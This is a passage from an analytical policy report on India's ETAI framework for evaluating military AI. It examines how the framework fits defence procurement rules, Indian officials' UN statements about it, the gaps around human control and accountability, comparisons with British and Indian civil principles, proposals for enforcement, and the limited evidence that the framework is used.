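India's armed forces buy major equipment under the Defence Acquisition Procedure (DAP). *Defence Acquisition Procedure 2020* (India's Ministry of Defence, 2020) devotes Chapter VIII to systems products and information and communication technology. India's Ministry of Defence (2020) marked the chapter as new in a draft it circulated that July. Gowri reports that the procedure, as revised in April 2024, applies this chapter to software-intensive programmes, including projects with "AI output as the main deliverable".

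That wording seems to cover the maintenance predictor if the air force bought it as a separate program. It fits less well when AI is one component of a drone or a tank sight, which the forces might buy under another chapter. Goussac and Boulanin observe that military AI is typically built into a larger system. Chapter IV has a separate route for systems that DRDO designs. A requirement to use ETAI that appeared only in Chapter VIII could therefore miss much of the AI that enters service.

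The ministry has drafted DAP 2026, which will replace DAP 2020 once approved, according to the announcement of 10 February 2026 carried in Aviation & Defence Universe's *Inviting comments on the draft Defence Acquisition Procedure DAP 2026* (2026). On 10 November, Business Standard's *Buying arms faster* (2026) still described DAP 2020 as the procedure that "governs" procurement.

Both the 2020 edition and the April 2024 revision came before ETAI's launch in October 2024, so an explicit reference to ETAI would most likely be in a later amendment, the 2026 edition or the documents for a particular purchase. The first page of the Ministry of Defence's online list of procurement documents, *Defence Procurement Procedure / DAP*, has no title that mentions ETAI. This is weak evidence that no requirement exists, because that page does not show the April 2024 revision either, and a requirement could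 be inside a document whose title does not mention ETAI. It is not established whether any procurement rule, tender or trial directive makes ETAI binding before induction.

A trial directive, which sets out the trials for a particular system, could naturally include such a requirement. According to the Confederation of Indian Industry's *Draft Defence Procurement Procedure 2020*, under the draft rules for systems designed by DRDO and state-owned manufacturers, the headquarters of the service concerned started the project and issued the directive. The developer then carried out a critical design review and built the prototype. If the final rules kept this order, a service could ask for an ETAI assessment while the design could still change, though perhaps after the developers had collected much of their data.

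Ordinary trials may not cover all five ETAI principles. Aviation & Defence Universe's *Indian Defence Minister Rajnath Singh unveils Defence Acquisition Procedure 2020* reported that the 2020 rules restrict trials to physical evaluation of core operational parameters and allow certificates for some other conditions. An army would probably count finding vehicles as a core parameter, but might not count fairness or privacy. The 2026 draft could shorten the process further by letting the services choose how to conduct quality-assurance trials, according to Asianet Newsable's *Draft DAP 2026 Aims to Boost Self-Reliance, Speed Up Acquisitions*. Janes reported that the draft also proposes "spiral designing", which normally means fielding an early version and improving it in stages. For AI, each stage could bring a retrained model that needs another assessment.

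ETAI's evaluators have not been named, and it is also unclear who could reject a system on their advice. The armed service that will use the system seems best placed to do so, since it can set the trials and decide whether the results meet its needs. But unless a rule or contract requires an ETAI assessment, a system that did badly in one could presumably still be inducted if it passed the ordinary trials.

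## What Indian diplomacy, military practice and independent analysts show

It is unclear whether the Indian armed forces must use ETAI, but Indian officials have cited it at least five times in United Nations debates and related disarmament talks since April 2025. These statements are the main official source on ETAI after its launch. They contain little about how an assessment works, but are relevant to whether the framework was finished and how it relates to the law of war.

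### From "is developing" to "has developed"

In December 2024, two months after the launch, the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on military AI. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025) includes India's reply of 1 April 2025. India listed the five principles in the same order as its defence ministry had, but wrote that it "is developing" the framework. India's *UNSG Submission*, an undated copy of the reply marked "Updated Version", uses the same tense.

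Indian officials soon began to describe the framework as already developed. Sibi George (2025), in *UNSC Open Debate on 'Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security'*, told the Security Council that India "has developed" it. News On AIR's *Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri stresses India's commitment to responsible use* (2026) reported a similar statement by Misri, whose speech appears in India's *High-Level Segment of the Conference on Disarmament* (2026). NDTV covered a speech by Ambassador Charanjeet Singh in Geneva in June 2026. The latest statement came from Kamaljeet Sehrawat, a member of parliament who spoke for India in the General Assembly's disarmament committee. IANS's *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation* (2026) quotes Sehrawat as saying "has developed", although its headline says "developing".

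| Date | Forum | Status of the framework | Principles named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2025 | Reply to the Secretary-General | "is developing" | All five |
| 24 September 2025 | Security Council | "has developed" | None |
| 24 February 2026 | Conference on Disarmament | "has developed" | Reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency |
| 15 June 2026 | Informal UN talks in Geneva | Developed, in NDTV's paraphrase | All five |
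| 21 October 2026 | First Committee of the General Assembly | "has developed" | Reliability, safety and transparency, as IANS reported them |

The April 2025 wording has several possible explanations. DRDO may have launched a first edition and kept revising it. "Framework" may have meant a whole system of evaluation, with trained staff and test facilities, which DRDO still had to build after writing the documents. Or the diplomats may have reused a paragraph from before the launch. The label "Updated Version" suggests that someone revised the reply at least once, which makes an oversight slightly less likely, although the revision may have concerned another paragraph. The later change of tense could reflect either a revision that DRDO completed in mid-2025 or a corrected mistake, and George did not announce a new edition.

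Fairness and privacy are missing from two of the lists, as they were from the reported speeches at the launch. India has probably not dropped them. Misri said that the five principles "include" the three he named, and Singh named all five four months later. Other governments consider both subjects relevant to military AI. In the UN's summary of the replies, states listed data bias, including gender bias, and the use of large amounts of personal data for training among the risks.

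India has also proposed the principles as a foundation for international discussions on regulating military AI. In the same reply, it said regulation should focus on how armed forces use AI, not on the technology or its components. The two positions are compatible if ETAI rates the risk of each use of a system separately.

A bigger difficulty is that other states have not read the criteria, so they cannot adopt them. The names of the principles alone give negotiators little to debate, because few governments would argue for unreliable or unsafe systems. According to NDTV, India presented the framework at a side event in Geneva on the day of Singh's speech. Delegates may have learned more there, but NDTV did not report what the presenters showed them.

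### Human control, accountability and the law of war

None of the five principles has human control, accountability or the law of war in its name, and a system could do well under all five while these questions remained unsettled. Suppose the targeting aid from the previous section sends an officer 30 proposed targets an hour, which leaves two minutes to check each one. The army then buys more drones, and the number rises to 240, or one every 15 seconds. The program's error rate, security and documentation stay the same, but the officer can no longer check the targets properly. Human control depends on staffing and time as well as software, so an evaluator who tested only the software would miss the problem.

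The law of war also requires judgements that accuracy cannot replace. Even if the program correctly identified a tank parked beside a crowded clinic, an attack would be unlawful under the rule of proportionality if the expected harm to civilians were excessive compared with the military advantage. Accountability is a separate problem. Investigators could use good logs to reconstruct a mistaken strike, but someone would still have to decide whether the officer, the commander who set the pace or the supplier should answer for it.

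India replies to this objection that it affirms these duties separately. In its April 2025 submission, it said that international humanitarian law "continues to apply fully" to military AI, including the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution, and that human judgement and oversight are essential. In Geneva, Singh went further, saying that responsibility for decisions on the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines" and that humans must keep oversight throughout a system's life. Misri had said in February that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. South Asia Monitor's *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* interprets that pledge as a clear endorsement of human accountability.

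This is good evidence that India's policy addresses the subject. The law binds the armed forces whether or not a technical document repeats it, and engineers may work better with a framework limited to properties they can test. But a speech in Geneva doesn't contain requirements that an evaluator can test a targeting aid against. For the policy to affect a particular system, ETAI's unpublished criteria or some other internal rule would have to turn it into such requirements, such as a minimum time for checking each target or a named officer who is accountable for each strike.

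At least one senior officer, Lieutenant General Vipul Singhal, a deputy chief of the army staff, has asked for firmer rules. According to Rediff's *AI in Defence*, Singhal told the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 18 February 2026 that he wanted human control "not as a slogan, but as law", with clear lists of the functions where AI may assist, where it may make recommendations and where humans must always decide. He also wanted the forces to certify and attack-test AI-enabled systems as they do weapons, because a program trained on clear satellite images will fail on grainy ones full of smoke and deception. This is close to ETAI's purpose. The news report does not mention ETAI, though Singhal may have done so in a part of the speech that the reporter left out.

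Requirements for human control would also have to change as systems become more autonomous. Gowri expects the armed forces to begin with people who validate a system's outputs, move to people who supervise and intervene when necessary, and eventually reach nearly full automation. An evaluator could time the human checks at the first stage, but not at the last, because people would no longer be making them. Control would then have to come from limits on where, when and against what the system may act. India may need such limits fairly soon. Ikigai Law's *Defence Dispatch* (2026) reports a parliamentary committee's confirmation that DRDO and state-owned defence companies are researching lethal autonomous weapons.

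### British and Indian civil principles

The British defence ministry's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, lists responsibility as one of five principles, alongside human-centricity, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Responsibility covers both who is accountable for a system's results and how people keep control of it. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, the wider British policy aims for "meaningful human control", and a later directive, JSP 936, requires "appropriate human oversight".

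India's civil principles also go further than ETAI on this point. Those that NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, set out in 2021 include accountability and human values, according to Mondaq's *India's multilayered, decentralised and principle-driven AI governance framework*. The table matches the three lists by subject, which takes some judgement because the headings are broad.

| Subject | ETAI | British defence | Indian civil |
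|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability and security | Reliability and Robustness; Safety and Security | Reliability | Safety; reliability |
| Openness about how a system works | Transparency | Understanding | Transparency |
| Equal treatment | Fairness | Bias and harm mitigation | Equality; inclusivity |
| Personal data | Privacy | No heading | Privacy |
| Accountability | No heading | Responsibility | Accountability |
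| Human control | No heading | Responsibility | Human values, loosely |

ETAI's principles resemble India's civilian AI principles more than Britain's military ones, except that they omit accountability. NITI Aayog published the civilian principles three years before ETAI's launch, so SAG could have included accountability. SAG may have left it to the military chain of command, which already assigns responsibility for the use of force, but no official has given a reason.

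The headings are limited evidence of what ETAI covers, because its unpublished criteria may include both accountability and human control. A heading alone would not solve the problem either, since a British assessor applying a requirement for "appropriate" oversight must still decide whether 15 seconds per target is enough.

A more practical difference is that Britain has published its directive. UK MoD's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, dated four weeks after ETAI's launch, gives object detection for surveillance and language models used in human resources as examples of what it covers, and excludes public search engines and predictive text in a phone's messaging app. A supplier can use these examples to work out whether the directive is likely to apply to its product. This suggests that a defence ministry can publish at least the scope and general requirements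 of its rules while keeping test results secret. Pandit and Kishore, of the Indian law firm JSA, describe ETAI's aim as letting military personnel, decision-makers and the public trust the technology. The public has little basis for that trust without any published criteria.

### Enforcement and the case for voluntary guidance

Gowri's main criticism of India's defence AI governance, which includes ETAI, is that it lacks "explicit, enforceable regulatory mechanisms". Organisations rely on internal practice, and no legislation sets penalties for ignoring it. Gowri also finds that defence and intelligence organisations develop AI in isolation from one another, and that India has less money and fewer skilled people for the work than other countries.

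Zain Pandit, a partner at the law firm JSA, similarly writes that limited coordination and a lack of legal enforceability hold back otherwise robust policies. Pandit's proposed remedies include a Defence AI Regulatory Authority, mandatory ethical assessments and more secure computing for military tests. Pandit and Nahar, also a lawyer at JSA, cite a shortage of computing power and data as another obstacle.

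The criticism about coordination seems easier to act on. If the army and the navy bought image-recognition programs built on the same open model, the army might discover that a certain paint pattern defeats its version. Unless the two services shared results, the navy might not learn of the weakness until an enemy exploited it. A shared register of known weaknesses would help, and the ministry could set one up without new legislation.

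The argument for legal penalties is weaker where the state is both developer and user. If a court fined DRDO for skipping an assessment, the money would move from one part of the government to another. Fines make more sense for private suppliers. The ministry could also refuse to induct any system that has not been assessed, which would be a stronger tool than fines and need no new law. An outside regulator would be more independent than SAG, which reports to the same Director General as the developers at CAIR. However, it would need staff with security clearances and expertise in military AI, and many of the people who qualify probably already work for DRDO.

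There is a reasonable case for keeping ETAI voluntary, at least at first. Nobody has published evidence on how well its criteria predict failures in the field, and a law that set a bad threshold could take years to amend. Developers may also be more open about weaknesses if a poor result does not automatically end their project. At a discussion covered in The Week's *AI in defence* (2025), Air Marshal Rajeev Sachdeva called India's Information Technology Act "completely inadequate" and wanted separate legal frameworks for defence AI, but warned against laws that would bind the military.

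Teams have most reason to skip a voluntary assessment when they are behind schedule or expect a bad result. Customers and journalists can put pressure on a company that skips safety tests on a public product, but they cannot do this when the product is secret. One compromise would be to make the assessment compulsory and the result advisory. A service could still accept a system that did badly, but a senior officer would have to sign a statement of the reasons. This would leave commanders free to act in an emergency and give investigators a record if something went wrong.

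EconoTimes' *India's TRAI Proposes AI Rules for Applicable Authorized Telecom Entities* (2026) describes a proposal from India's telecom regulator that would require telecom companies to approve AI systems before use and report serious incidents. India has published no equivalent requirements for military targeting aids.

### Evidence that anyone uses ETAI

Ikigai Law counts more than 75 active AI projects across the armed forces. The navy has a translation tool, Antarbhashi.AI, and an ocean surveillance system, TRIDENT-SAMUDRA, which it unveiled in March 2026. The army set up an AI laboratory with the company CoRover in February. Ikigai Law does not connect any of these to ETAI.

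The most important recent agreement is with Sarvam, an Indian company that builds large language models. On 27 October 2026, six days after Sehrawat's speech, Sarvam announced a memorandum of understanding with Headquarters Integrated Defence Staff, which coordinates the three services. Rediff's *India's Defence Gets AI Boost With Sarvam Partnership* (2026) calls it a five-year umbrella agreement. Hindustan Times' *Armed forces sign MoU with Sarvam to boost AI capabilities* (2026) lists research, knowledge management, training and decision support among the areas of cooperation.

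Some of the work could carry high risks. According to IANS's *Defence Ministry arm, Sarvam sign pact for tri-service AI projects* (2026), the agreement supports a ministry policy whose focus areas include target acquisition and combining data "across the sensor-to-shooter loop", with human oversight of operational decisions. The services will also share the same foundation models, which are general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. A hidden weakness in a shared model could therefore affect programs in all three services, but evaluators could also test that model thoroughly once and then concentrate on how each service uses it.

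The press accounts of the agreement mention human oversight but not ETAI. This does not rule out an ETAI requirement, because the memorandum covers several projects and detailed testing terms would normally appear in the contract for each one. A contract for target acquisition would be an obvious place for them.

India's statements at the UN, Ikigai Law's survey and the reports on Sarvam do not identify any system that has gone through an ETAI assessment, give any results or mention training for evaluators. Secrecy could explain much of this, since detailed results would help an enemy find weaknesses. But India could reveal at little risk that it had assessed a translation tool or trained 50 evaluators. Its diplomats had good reason to give such an example when they promoted the framework abroad. They are not known to have done so, which is modest evidence that ETAI had seen little use by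 October 2026.
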